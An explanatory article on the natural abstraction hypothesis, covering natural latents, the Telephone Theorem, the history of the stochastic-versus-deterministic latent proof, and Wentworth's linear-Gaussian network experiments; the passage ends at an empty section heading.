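# Natural abstractions: whether they exist and whether limited learners can find them

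## What is a natural abstraction, and why is its existence a separate matter from finding it?

A natural abstraction is a short summary of some part of the world that keeps the information relevant to other parts and drops the rest. It is also a summary that many different kinds of minds would arrive at independently. The standard example is the temperature of a gas. The natural abstraction hypothesis says that most of the physical world can be summarized this way, and that people and other learning systems, including artificial neural networks, tend to settle on the same summaries. Philosophers have long disputed the related idea of natural kinds, which are categories that follow real structure in the world rather than human convention.

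John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want), leads the research programme on the natural abstraction hypothesis, and David Lorell has since joined him. Their interest is partly practical. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the exact positions of atoms. If an AI system forms the same concepts as people do, researchers have some hope of finding those concepts inside it and using them to state what people want, but much less hope if its concepts are alien.

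The programme has proved theorems about when a good summary exists. The hypothesis also requires that a mind with finite computing power and data be able to find that summary, which is a separate question.

### A gas and its temperature

A gas can be modeled as many hard balls bouncing in a sealed box without losing energy. A full description gives the position and velocity of every ball, but very little of that information helps predict the gas's later state, because the motion is chaotic. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth estimated that each collision roughly doubles the error in a ball's direction. At that rate, an error of one part in a billion makes the direction unpredictable after about thirty collisions. Only conserved quantities stay predictable. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) lists these as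 the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box.

According to a post titled *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, the rest of the information survives as relations between the leading digits of the balls' positions and velocities and digits far too small to measure. The post compares this to two coins flipped in secret. Someone who hears only that the coins landed the same way up learns how the two results are related, but not how either coin landed.

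A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that helps explain what they do observe. A natural latent is one that has two properties, redundancy and mediation, exactly or approximately. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an explanatory post from the natural abstractions programme, illustrates both with the temperature of a gas near equilibrium. Redundancy means that an observer can work out the temperature from any one of several widely separated chunks of the gas. Mediation means that once an observer knows the temperature, studying the molecules in one chunk tells them nothing more about a distant chunk.

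Temperature is a sufficient summary only if the chunks are separated, because neighbouring molecules affect one another in ways that temperature does not capture. If the gas can expand, leak or take in more molecules, the observer also needs either the pressure or the density, since the ideal gas law gives the other. The right summary of a gas therefore depends on the set-up and on which parts of the gas are chosen.

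### The hypothesis and its three sub-claims

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits the hypothesis into three:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system holds all the information that is relevant far away.
- **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence.** Minds of many different designs learn and use roughly the same summaries.

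Wentworth called abstractability and human-compatibility empirical claims. He called convergence "a more mathematical claim", which researchers would ideally settle by proving theorems, with experiments to help them work out which theorems to prove. The post proposes a different experiment for each claim. Researchers could test abstractability by simulating a realistic system in detail and checking whether the information that reaches distant parts is low-dimensional. They could test human-compatibility by checking whether that information matches anything a person would recognise. They could test convergence by training a learner in an environment whose abstractions they already know, then searching for those abstractions inside the learner.

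The gas is good evidence for abstractability in one case, and a favourable one, since physicists had the answer long before anyone posed the question this way. The programme does not claim that every human concept is a natural abstraction. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth allowed that people sometimes miss the natural boundary, and suggested that one sign of this is that they share a word but keep confusing one another when they use it.

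### How to measure what one thing reveals about another

The rest of the argument uses a few quantities from information theory, and one example can illustrate them all. A drawer holds two coins. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone takes a coin without looking and flips it twice. X₁ and X₂ are the results of the flips, and Λ is the identity of the coin.

Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty in bits. To someone who does not know which coin it is, heads and tails are equally likely, so a flip has an entropy of 1 bit. For someone who does know, the remaining uncertainty is the conditional entropy, H(X|Λ), which is 0.47 bits.

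Mutual information is how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). The two flips match 82% of the time and share 0.32 bits of mutual information.

Mediation means that two quantities are conditionally independent given a third. Once you know the third, learning one of the two gives you no more information about the other: P(x₁,x₂|λ) = P(x₁|λ) × P(x₂|λ). If you know the coin is the heads-heavy one, the chance of two heads is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the 0.32 bits shared by the flips drop to zero.

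A sufficient statistic is a function f of some data x that keeps all the information the data contain about a chosen target λ, so P(λ|x) = P(λ|f(x)). If the target is which coin was flipped and the data are ten flips, the number of heads is sufficient. Eight heads put the odds on the heads-heavy coin at 531,441 to 1, regardless of their order.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes using a model Q when the true distribution is P: D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂[p(x)/q(x)]. Treating the 90% coin as fair takes an average of 0.53 extra bits per flip.

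Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use two of these quantities to measure how close a latent is to being natural. KL divergence measures how far it falls short of mediation, and the conditional entropy of the latent given a single part measures how far it falls short of redundancy. In the drawer example, the identity of the coin mediates perfectly between two flips but falls well short of redundancy, because one flip still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is. If each part is instead a batch of ten flips, the uncertainty shrinks to about 0.003 bits. Changing only the choice of parts therefore makes the coin's identity a very good approximate natural latent.

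### Four questions

The word "find" covers several things, and it helps to ask about them separately:

1. Does a good summary exist?
2. Can anyone compute it, given the full probability distribution of the system?
3. Can a learner find it from a limited number of samples, without being given the distribution?
4. Does gradient descent learn it? (Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network: many small changes to its parameters, each chosen to reduce its error.)

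The last three concern bounded learners, meaning learners with limited computing time, memory and examples. A method is efficient, in the technical sense used here, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For a system of n = 100 parts, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. This definition is crude, because it counts a method that takes n²⁰ steps as efficient even though that is too slow to be practical. But complexity theorists state most of their results in terms of it.

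A system may have no natural latent to find. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of three flips of a coin of unknown bias, with each flip counting as one part. Redundancy requires that an observer can recover the latent from the first flip alone, so a latent that carries any information must be equivalent to the first flip. But the other two flips do not reveal the first, and they are not independent of each other given it, so no natural latent exists. With 1,000 flips in two batches of 500, the bias qualifies because either batch gives a fair estimate of it. Wentworth and Lorell give a similar example with 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias.

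Computing the summary is trivial for the die, where it only requires counting the faces, but it is not trivial in general. Jenner, Lang and Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of the programme, quote Wentworth on patches of wood in a chair. A table of the patches' joint distribution grows exponentially with the number of patches, so a hundred patches with ten states each need 10¹⁰⁰ entries. That rules out the obvious method, but a cleverer one might exist.

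The review gives a stronger example, the one-way permutation, which is a reversible scrambling that is easy to carry out but in practice impossible to undo. A number and its scrambled version have the greatest possible mutual information, yet someone who has only the scrambled version can't in practice recover the number. Now suppose that two screens show the same secret number, each scrambled by a different, unrelated one-way permutation. Each screen determines the secret, and the screens are independent given the secret. The secret is therefore an exact natural latent, and the distribution can be written down in a line or two, but nobody can in practice work out the secret from either screen. Entropy and mutual information don't reflect this difficulty because neither measures the number of computing steps.

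Learning from samples is a different problem. A statistician who knows that 500 rolls are independent throws of one die can use them to estimate the chance of each face to within about two percentage points. A learner that assumes nothing about how the rolls relate must treat a run of twenty rolls as one of 6²⁰ possible sequences, about 3.7 quadrillion, and will almost never see the same sequence twice. The die and its summary are the same in both cases, but the statistician does better because she started with the right assumptions.

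*Natural Latents: The Concepts* makes a similar argument about words. Learning an arbitrary yes-or-no rule for one-megabyte images, such as whether a picture contains a dog, would take about 2^8,000,000 labelled examples. People learn the word "dog" from roughly one to five. They must therefore already have a short list of candidate meanings when they meet the word, and the programme proposes that natural latents make up that list. The arithmetic shows that a short list exists, but not what is on it or that a mind unlike ours would have the same one.

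Even if a natural abstraction exists, a network trained by gradient descent may not learn it in a recognisable form. Suppose a network trains on rolls of many dice until it predicts the next roll as well as possible. Counting how often each face came up would be enough for that, but the network could predict equally well without storing the counts in any recognisable form. Wentworth said in the AXRP interview that an optimal system could encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt it on the way out, with what looks like noise in between. Wentworth guessed that something besides optimality favours natural abstractions, perhaps that training tends to find solutions that still work after small changes to the parameters or the data. This all assumes that training reaches the best possible predictions, which it may not.

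### Why convergence needs more than existence

Convergence is a claim about what minds learn, so it depends on all four answers. The mathematics has mostly addressed existence. Wentworth was asked in 2022 which kinds of agent would share their abstractions, and he replied that the maths did not explicitly address this yet. Jenner and colleagues found in 2023 that no theorem so far implied any version of the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. In a review posted beneath their article, a reader asked for more learning theory, covering how many examples and how much computation a mind would need.

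Wentworth and Lorell write that convergence "wasn't the main focus" of their 2025 paper, but they offer an intuitive case for it. A natural latent, where one exists, is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts. A system that predicts one part from another through a narrow internal channel should therefore tend to carry that variable and little else. This is plausible, but it assumes the system can find the variable, which it could not do in the example of the two scrambled screens.

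Learners could also converge without natural abstractions in the full sense. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, argues that learners may agree because they share data, sensors and training pressures, much as sharks and dolphins share a shape. Its main example is image classifiers, which agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples but label an apple a toaster after a change too slight for a person to notice. On this view, agreement between similar learners is weak evidence about the world because it may only reflect their similarity.

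A reader replied under the post that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use little time and memory, are nearly universal. That may be right, and if it is, much of the hypothesis would still hold. But the argument then depends mainly on the learner's limits, and the same limits that push a learner towards a small summary can also prevent it from finding that summary.

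## What do the existence theorems prove, and what do they assume?

The programme has two main results about when good summaries exist. The Telephone Theorem of 2021 is about information that passes through many intermediate layers. The natural latent theorems, which Wentworth and Lorell put into their present form in 2025, are about two parts of a system and the different latents that observers might use to connect them. Both results are about probability distributions, and neither describes learning, because they assume observers who already have the right distribution and can calculate anything from it without computational limits.

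### What survives a long chain

Wentworth's post *The Telephone Theorem* compares information travelling over a physical distance to a message in the game of telephone, which gets garbled as players whisper it down a line. A thermometer on the far side of a kitchen gets its information about a hot toaster through many layers of air, each of which affects the next. If M₀ is the state of the toaster and M₁, M₂ and so on are the states of successive layers, each layer's state depends on the earlier states only through the one just before it, so the sequence is a Markov chain.

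The first half of the proof has four steps:

1. The mutual information I(M₀;Mₙ) never rises as n grows. This is the data processing inequality: nothing a player does to a message can add information about the original.
2. Mutual information is never negative.
3. A quantity that never rises and cannot fall below zero must approach some limit, provided it was finite to begin with.
4. Near that limit, each further step loses almost nothing. Any information that lasts must therefore pass through the later steps almost perfectly.

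Suppose each player in a game of telephone passes on a yes or a no and gets it wrong 1% of the time. The first listener has 0.92 bits of information about the original answer, and the hundredth has 0.013. If the players instead pass on a longer message, garbling its words but always keeping its length, the last player still receives a message of the original length.

The second half of the proof identifies what carries the surviving information. If the step from Mₙ to Mₙ₊₁ loses no information about M₀, then someone who hears Mₙ should reach the same conclusions about M₀ as someone who hears Mₙ₊₁, for every pair of messages that can occur together. Let fₙ(m) be those conclusions, meaning the full set of probabilities P(M₀ | Mₙ = m). Then fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1. Wentworth calls this kind of equality a deterministic constraint. The value of f is a conserved quantity that contains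 everything the message reveals about M₀. In the sealed box of gas, where the layers are snapshots at successive times, energy and the other conserved quantities play this role.

No single step has to be lossless. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, cuts two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an independent error of about 1 mm, so no length passes exactly from one generation to the next. But the tenth generation has 1,024 pieces, and their average length typically differs from the ninth generation's average by only 0.03 mm. The changes shrink so quickly that, even after infinitely many generations, the average estimates the original's length as well as one direct measurement with a 1 mm error. With one copy per generation instead of two, the typical error would reach 10 mm after a hundred generations and keep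 growing.

Jenner and colleagues later gave a full proof that covers such cases. They showed that the quantities fₙ(Mₙ) converge for any Markov chain of discrete or continuous variables, under the usual technical conditions.

A reader complained under Wentworth's post that the theorem is close to a tautology, because the probabilities of M₀ are enough to predict M₀ and those probabilities eventually stop changing. That is a fair description of the mathematics. Energy is a useful summary of a gas because a physicist can calculate it without first working out everything the gas reveals about its past. The theorem instead defines f as the result of working all of that out. The reader had no idea how to find simpler conserved quantities in a general system. The reader also noticed that the theorem summarizes the distant messages to infer M₀. Everyday concepts, though, more often summarize something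 nearby to predict many things far away.

A further objection, from Jenner and colleagues, is that theorems about infinite distance miss most useful abstractions. A spinning gear's speed, for example, matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases information about it long before that information could matter in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed in 2023 that the theory needed to handle finite systems, and the programme used natural latents to do this.

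### A mediator determines anything redundant

Natural latents need only two parts, X₁ and X₂. Two observers, Alice and Bob, can assign the same probabilities to everything the parts might do and still explain the connection between them with quite different latents. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous the problem that two theories can agree about every possible observation but share no internal structure. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, if all she knows about it is that it mediates between the parts.

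Their central theorem is that if a latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, then Λ determines any quantity R that an observer can work out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

The proof for two parts is short. Since R can be read off either part, R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given any value of Λ, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are also always equal, so if they varied, learning one would reveal the other, which contradicts their independence. So each value of Λ allows only one value of R.

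The approximate version replaces "determines" with "leaves little uncertainty about". Let ε_med = I(X₁;X₂|Λ) be the mediation error, and let ε₁ = H(R|X₁) and ε₂ = H(R|X₂) be the two redundancy errors. Two inequalities are enough:

- H(R|Λ) ≤ I(R;X₁|Λ) + ε₁. Someone who knows Λ could also look at X₁. That would remove some of their uncertainty about R and leave at most ε₁.
- I(R;X₁|Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₂. Once Λ is known, X₁ can be informative about R only by being informative about X₂, or about whatever part of R is missing from X₂.

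Together they give H(R|Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂. Small errors in the assumptions therefore lead to small errors in the conclusion, at least when there are only two parts.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times (X₁), then another 1,000 times (X₂). She doesn't know the coin's bias, Λ, and before starting she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She takes the median of the first batch, R, which amounts to recording whether heads or tails came up more often. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med = 0. The first batch determines its own median, so ε₁ = 0. The second batch usually has the same median, but not always, and summing over all 1,001 × 1,001 pairs of head counts gives ε₂ = 0.058 bits.

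A rough check gives nearly the same figure. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so Carol is in real doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of a half. That covers 6% of the range, and her uncertainty there is about one bit, so the average over the whole range is about 0.06 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell apply the larger redundancy error to both batches, getting a bound of 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two errors separate, as they suggest in an exercise, lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. Someone who knows the bias actually has about 0.041 bits of uncertainty about the median.

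*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post from the programme, uses "approximately determined" to mean only that the conditional entropy is near zero. It leaves open whether some function then gives the right answer with high probability. One does, because by a standard inequality the best guess is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits. Under the 0.12-bit bound, someone who knew the coin's bias could therefore guess the median with at most a 6% chance of error.

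### Minimality, uniqueness and translation

A natural latent both mediates and is redundant, so the theorem applies to it in two ways. It is the smallest mediator, because any other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant quantity, because it determines all the others. If two latents are natural, each determines the other, so they differ only in how their values are labeled, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

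*Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, illustrates these relations with two distant chunks of a gas, whose natural latent is pressure and temperature together. A fact such as "the temperature is above 50°C" is redundant, since it can be learned from either chunk, but it is too coarse to mediate. A complete record of all the gas between the chunks mediates, but it contains far more information than can be learned from either chunk. Pressure and temperature together contain more information than the first and less than the second, and anyone with the complete record could calculate them.

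These facts imply half of the guaranteed translation theorem. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediator Bob uses as his latent.

Conversely, only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. The proof uses the fact that X₁ itself mediates between X₁ and X₂, because someone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Bob could therefore use a copy of X₁ as his latent or, by symmetry, a copy of X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could choose, then it is a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

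The converse concerns a guarantee that must hold for every possible Bob, so it doesn't rule out translation between particular people whose latents aren't natural. In the drawer example, with single flips as the parts, the coin's identity is far from natural, yet two people who both think in terms of "the heads-heavy coin" will understand each other perfectly. They have no guarantee that a third person, with a different model of the same flips, would have the same idea. Translation is also guaranteed in only one direction. Bob can recover Alice's latent from his, but his may contain a great deal that hers leaves out, unless his is natural too.

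### When a natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists if and only if some functions f₁ and f₂ satisfy both redundancy and mediation. Redundancy requires f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, which is a deterministic constraint between the parts X₁ and X₂. Mediation requires the parts to be independent given that shared value.

Suppose a dealer secretly picks hearts or spades, then deals Alice and Bob each a random card of that suit from separate packs. The suit is an exact natural latent because either card reveals it and, within a suit, the two ranks are unrelated. In a table with Alice's 26 possible cards as rows and Bob's as columns, the probabilities form two solid blocks, hearts with hearts and spades with spades, and every other entry is zero. Whenever an exact natural latent exists, the table has this block structure, and the latent is the block's label.

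The exact latent depends on the zeros, the combinations of cards that never occur. If every combination had some chance of occurring, f₁ would have to equal f₂ for every combination, so both would be constant. An exact natural latent would then exist only if the two cards were independent, and it would contain no information. If the dealer gives Bob the wrong suit 1% of the time, the exact latent no longer exists, though the suit of Alice's card is still an approximate latent, with an error of 0.08 bits. Since real systems nearly always have some noise of this kind, most of the theory's practical value depends on its approximate form.

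The same condition connects natural latents to long chains. Wentworth and Lorell consider a process that conserves one component of its state over some period and thoroughly scrambles the rest. The conserved component is then an approximate natural latent between the initial and final states.

The bounds get worse as the number of parts grows, which is another reason to group coin flips or die rolls into large batches. Wentworth and Lorell call their bound "quite poor" when each of 1,000 rolls counts as a part.

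### Latents that contain noise

The programme has used two definitions of a natural latent. The 2025 paper uses the deterministic one, which requires each part alone to leave almost no uncertainty about the latent. The older, stochastic definition is weaker. It requires only that, once an observer has seen one part, the other adds almost no information about the latent, so I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) must both be small. The observer may still be quite unsure of the latent's value.

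A reader explained the difference between stochastic and deterministic natural latents with a bathroom mirror. A foggy mirror and goose pimples both depend on the temperature. If someone who has observed either one would learn nothing more about the temperature from the other, then the temperature is a stochastic natural latent, even though neither observation gives a reading in degrees. The deterministic version would be whether the temperature is above or below the point where the mirror fogs. Another reader pointed out that the example works only if goose pimples appear at about the same temperature as the fog.

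In Carol's coin example, no finite batch of flips determines a real-valued bias exactly, so the bias cannot satisfy the deterministic definition. Under the stochastic definition, it has no mediation error and a redundancy error of about half a bit for each batch, because a second batch doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimate. This redundancy error does not shrink as the batches get longer, but the information they share grows, reaching about 3.9 bits for batches of 1,000. The bias is therefore approximately natural only in the sense that its error is small relative to the shared information. Carol could use a deterministic substitute by recording which tenth of the range, such as 30–40%, contains the first batch's share of heads. This substitute has about 0.4 bits of redundancy error and 1 bit of mediation error, a total of 1.4 bits compared with 1 bit for the bias itself.

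Allowing noise creates problems. Two stochastic natural latents over the same parts may each include their own random noise, so they need not determine each other. The stochastic version of the main theorem also needs an extra condition to exclude cases in which a latent combines a random bit with a bit of X₁ so that the result looks unrelated to either unless the other is known. The deterministic definition avoids both problems, but stochastic latents are easier to look for in data. Researchers in the programme therefore wanted a theorem showing that wherever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a nearly as good deterministic one exists too.

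This is easy when there are no errors, because the block label is always available and any noise can be dropped. The approximate case has had a troubled history. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". The proof replaced the latent with a fresh value drawn from P(Λ|X₁), a step called resampling. The new latent satisfies one redundancy condition exactly, and the proof relied on a lemma under which the error on the other condition would grow only by a small factor.

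That October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the lemma was false. Its proof used an approximation to KL divergence that is accurate only when two distributions assign nearly the same probability to each outcome, but the distributions in the proof did not always do so. Gillen and Harwood found a case in which the error grew more than tenfold, and further work found cases in which it grew without limit.

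Lorell published a partial repair at the end of the month, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average. Its square root, unlike KL divergence, behaves like a distance, so going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. When errors are measured this way, resampling leaves each error at no more than five times the sum of the original three. Lorell was unsure whether the programme should change its measure of error to suit the proof.

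In January 2026 Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen reported numerical evidence that the original conjecture was true after all. For parts with two possible states each, the best deterministic latent they found had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. A harder search over parts with three states gave a similar figure. They also noted that two trivial deterministic latents are always available. A constant latent has a total error of I(X₁;X₂), and a copy of X₁ has an error of H(X₁|X₂). A bound on the deterministic error is therefore informative only if it is lower than both.

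Lorell found a valid proof in August 2026, after about a month of work with AI models, and a computer has checked it. The proof shows that for any two parts with finitely many states, some deterministic latent has a total error at most C times that of any stochastic latent. The first version had C = 1,771. Contributors have since reduced this to 96, and others have shown that C must be at least 1.948. A similar result covers any number of parts, with a constant that depends on the number of parts.

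The existence question is therefore settled, but the constant is still too large for most uses. With C = 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees that a deterministic one exists with an error below 0.1 bits. For Carol's coin, the theorem guarantees only an error of at most 96 bits, although the two batches share fewer than four bits. The proof also doesn't show how to construct the deterministic latent. These limits don't affect the translation theorem, which uses the deterministic definition and doesn't need the faulty lemma.

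### What the theorems take for granted

The theorems assume that Alice and Bob already have the same predictive distribution for the two parts. Real learners with finite data never agree exactly, and most of learning consists of getting close. The theorems allow for errors in mediation and redundancy but not for disagreement about the observations. Small disagreements probably do little harm, and the 2025 paper includes a lemma that would help to prove this. But KL divergence is an average, so two models can be very close by that measure even if their predictions about rare events are completely different.

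**Complete mediation** requires Bob's latent to account for all, or nearly all, of the connection between the parts. If the parts share 20 bits and Bob's latent captures only 15, then ε_med is 5 bits, and up to 5 bits of Alice's latent may be missing from his. The same applies to a learner that has so far picked up only some of the structure in its data.

The theorems assume that the world has already been divided into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and a different division can completely change the result. Jenner and colleagues describe two particles that are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. If each particle counts as a part, the shared sign is redundant. But physicists often describe the same system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The sign then appears only in the centre of mass, so it is no longer redundant.

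Wentworth replied that physics supplies a strongly preferred division, because things interact with their neighbours. An agent would not normally sense a variable that mixes the states of five separate patches of space. The way an observer describes the inside of each patch is still arbitrary, but it does not affect which information the patches share.

Jenner was not convinced, because physicists find the centre of mass of many particles a reasonable variable even though it mixes distant things together. Many small changes of description, each confined to one neighbourhood, can also add up to a change that spans the whole system. Wentworth's reply works well for creatures with eyes and skin, whose data arrive already arranged in space. It is weaker for a system trained on text or company accounts, where it is not obvious what counts as a neighbouring part. Locality also rules out some divisions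 but doesn't pick out a single one. Carol's flips are equally local whether she takes them one at a time or in groups of a thousand, but only the large groups have a useful natural latent.

These theorems place no limit on computation. In them, "Bob's latent determines Alice's" means that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists. The theorems would still hold if evaluating that function took longer than the age of the universe, as it could for the secret number on the two scrambled screens.

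### What remains unproved

The hypothesis requires summaries to be much smaller than the systems they describe. In 2021 Wentworth wrote that this claim was "basically proven" if the proofs held up, but acknowledged that the proofs did not yet address the summary's dimension. Jenner and colleagues objected that the claim was precisely that this dimension is low.

A reader's comment beneath Harwood and Gillen's post illustrates the gap with two strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, so if k is a million, the "summary" is a million bits long. Wentworth conceded the point in 2023, describing the earlier statement as "a bit overexcited at the time". Wentworth had expected from experience with physics that deterministic constraints would be few in practice, but now thought this was "arguably not true in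 general at all". The related generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem does not fill the gap, because it assumes a low-dimensional summary and derives other consequences from it. The observation that most physical systems have small summaries is well supported, but it comes from physics rather than from these theorems.

The theorems also don't divide a summary into separate concepts. Any patch of a spinning gear reveals both its speed of rotation and its temperature, so the natural latent contains both. But a natural latent is unique only up to relabelling, and the sum and difference of speed and temperature (in some fixed units) describe the same latent. People treat speed and temperature as the two separate concepts, but the theorems give no reason to prefer them to their sum and difference. If two minds share a latent but divide it differently, each can in principle translate the other's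 concepts, yet they may have no single concept in common.

The largest gap in these theorems is that they don't show which latents a learner will use. The translation theorem identifies the latents Alice should use if she wants a guarantee, but it gives no reason to think that she will use them, or that training would lead a network to do so. Its proof depends on allowing Bob to memorize all of X₁, even though a complete copy of X₁ is about as far from a shared concept as a latent can get. To rule out such a Bob, a theorem about what learners select would have to limit or penalize the use of something the existing theorems leave unrestricted, such as memory, data or computing time.

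## What has the programme claimed and tried on computing abstractions?

In 2021 Wentworth planned to build a program that would take a low-level simulation of a system and return the system's natural abstractions. Given a simulation of every atom in a spinning gear, for example, it should return the gear's rotation speed and temperature. All three experiments he had proposed for testing the hypothesis needed such a tool. Because a simulation already determines the probability distribution, the program would only have to compute a summary of that distribution, without learning anything from samples.

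### Two obstacles

Summarising what one region of a system reveals about a distant one requires finding which states of the first region lead to the same probabilities for the second. Those states can share one value of the summary. The direct way to compute the probabilities is to sum over every possible state of everything in between, which is #P-hard in general.

#P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems that ask for the number of solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. One example is counting the ways to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Checking one colouring is easy, but a map of 50 countries has about 7 × 10²³ colourings. A problem is #P-hard if an efficient method for it would also solve every problem in this class efficiently. Calculating probabilities in a network of variables is #P-hard because a network can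 encode any such puzzle. Let each country pick a colour at random, and let one more variable record whether the result is valid. The probability that it is valid, multiplied by 3⁵⁰, is the number of valid colourings. Most complexity theorists believe that no efficient method exists.

This applies only to the worst case, and many networks are easy. In a chain of 100 variables with ten states each, a program can pass a list of ten probabilities from one link to the next and finish after about 10,000 multiplications. Wentworth acknowledged in *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021) that the problem might not usually be intractable in practice, but wrote that the programme would need approximations from the start.

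The other obstacle is space, because a table of joint probabilities grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the table for two parts is small enough to write down, finding an exact natural latent is easy. An algorithm links a state of one part to a state of the other whenever the two can occur together, then finds the connected groups, in time roughly proportional to the size of the table. Since people use abstractions without storing exponentially large tables, Wentworth expected a more compact format to exist.

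### A network in which the calculation is easy

Wentworth started with linear-Gaussian networks, which avoid both obstacles. Each variable is a weighted sum of the few variables that feed into it, plus its own normally distributed noise. The averages and covariances of the variables describe the whole distribution (a covariance measures how strongly two variables vary together), and the remaining calculations are standard matrix operations. For 50,000 variables there are 2.5 billion covariances, which is large but manageable, whereas a table of the joint states of 50,000 on–off switches would have more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries.

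The network represents a solid object whose molecules pull on their neighbours while heat jostles them. To imitate physical space, Wentworth took about 50,000 points on a plane, joined neighbouring points into triangles, and used the sides of the triangles as the network's connections. He drew the weights from a normal distribution with a variance of two-thirds.

He then picked three neighbourhoods at random and asked how many numbers someone would need from the first to predict each of the others as well as possible. In a Gaussian system, the answer is the number of non-zero singular values of the covariance matrix between the two neighbourhoods. A singular value decomposition breaks that matrix into pairs of matching patterns, one in each neighbourhood, and each singular value gives the strength of one pair. The largest five were:

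| | Neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Neighbourhoods 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 599,000 | 750 billion |
| 2nd | 122 | 59 billion |
| 3rd | 0.19 | 251 million |
| 4th | 0.0010 | 2,239 |
| 5th | 0.0002 | 14.6 |

Computers round off their arithmetic, so a value that should be zero can come out as a small number. Wentworth trusted values down to about a hundred-millionth of the largest, which leaves three in each column. His more cautious upper limits on that count were seven and eight. The first two neighbourhoods contained 109 and 129 variables, so the summary was far smaller than either.

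The summaries also agreed. The two strongest patterns in neighbourhood 1 were almost the same (correlations of about 0.996) whichever distant neighbourhood he compared it with. The hypothesis predicts this, since a natural abstraction should not depend much on the observer.

One worry was that the method had merely recovered the neighbourhood's boundary. All influence passes through the boundary variables, so they are always a sufficient summary, and they are the same for every distant observer. Wentworth checked this by expanding a neighbourhood step by step. The number of boundary variables grew, but the number of summary variables stayed flat.

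Other runs gave similar results, with summaries of two to five variables, unless the chosen neighbourhoods overlapped or were very close together. Wentworth also tried random networks in which almost any two variables are only a few steps apart. Their summaries had 10 or 12 variables and matched only some of the time. He had set the weights at the border between two uninteresting cases. With weaker weights, noise wipes out all information over a distance, and with stronger ones, a single pattern dominates the whole network. He argued that a system that abstracts well at this border should do so everywhere, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

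An efficient method therefore exists for linear-Gaussian systems, and the summaries it finds in these random networks are small. But random networks are an easy case. A signal that crosses many layers is multiplied by one random matrix after another, and in long products of random matrices a few patterns usually come to dominate exponentially. A reader pointed out that real systems often contain parts that adjust themselves to hold something steady, as a thermostat does, and random weights would rarely produce these. The experiment also measures size in dimensions rather than bits, and a pattern with a small covariance can still carry a good deal of information if it varies little in both places.

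### Why chaos blocked the next step

Wentworth hoped to extend the method to nonlinear systems by treating each small region of their behaviour as approximately linear. He expected to calculate how fast nearby trajectories separate in each region and use those rates to work out which information chaos erases. He had abandoned the idea by September 2021 because the behaviour within each region is not enough to determine which information is lost.

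Repeatedly doubling a number on an infinite line shows why. Two nearby starting points move twice as far apart at each step, but no information disappears. Someone who measures the final position can halve it once for each doubling to find the starting point more precisely than they measured the end.

If the number instead lies on a circle of circumference 1, each doubling keeps only the fractional part. Nearby points separate at the same rate as before, but each doubling also discards the leading binary digit. After 30 steps, someone who measures the position to ten binary digits learns digits 31 to 40 of the starting number and nothing about the first 30.

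The linear approximation is multiplication by two at every point on both the line and the circle. Information disappears on the circle because trajectories return to where they have already been, which no small region shows. Wentworth gave the same reason for chaotic systems in general. Local approximations can still show how quickly trajectories diverge, but the tool had to identify which information survives.

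### Replacing integrals with equations

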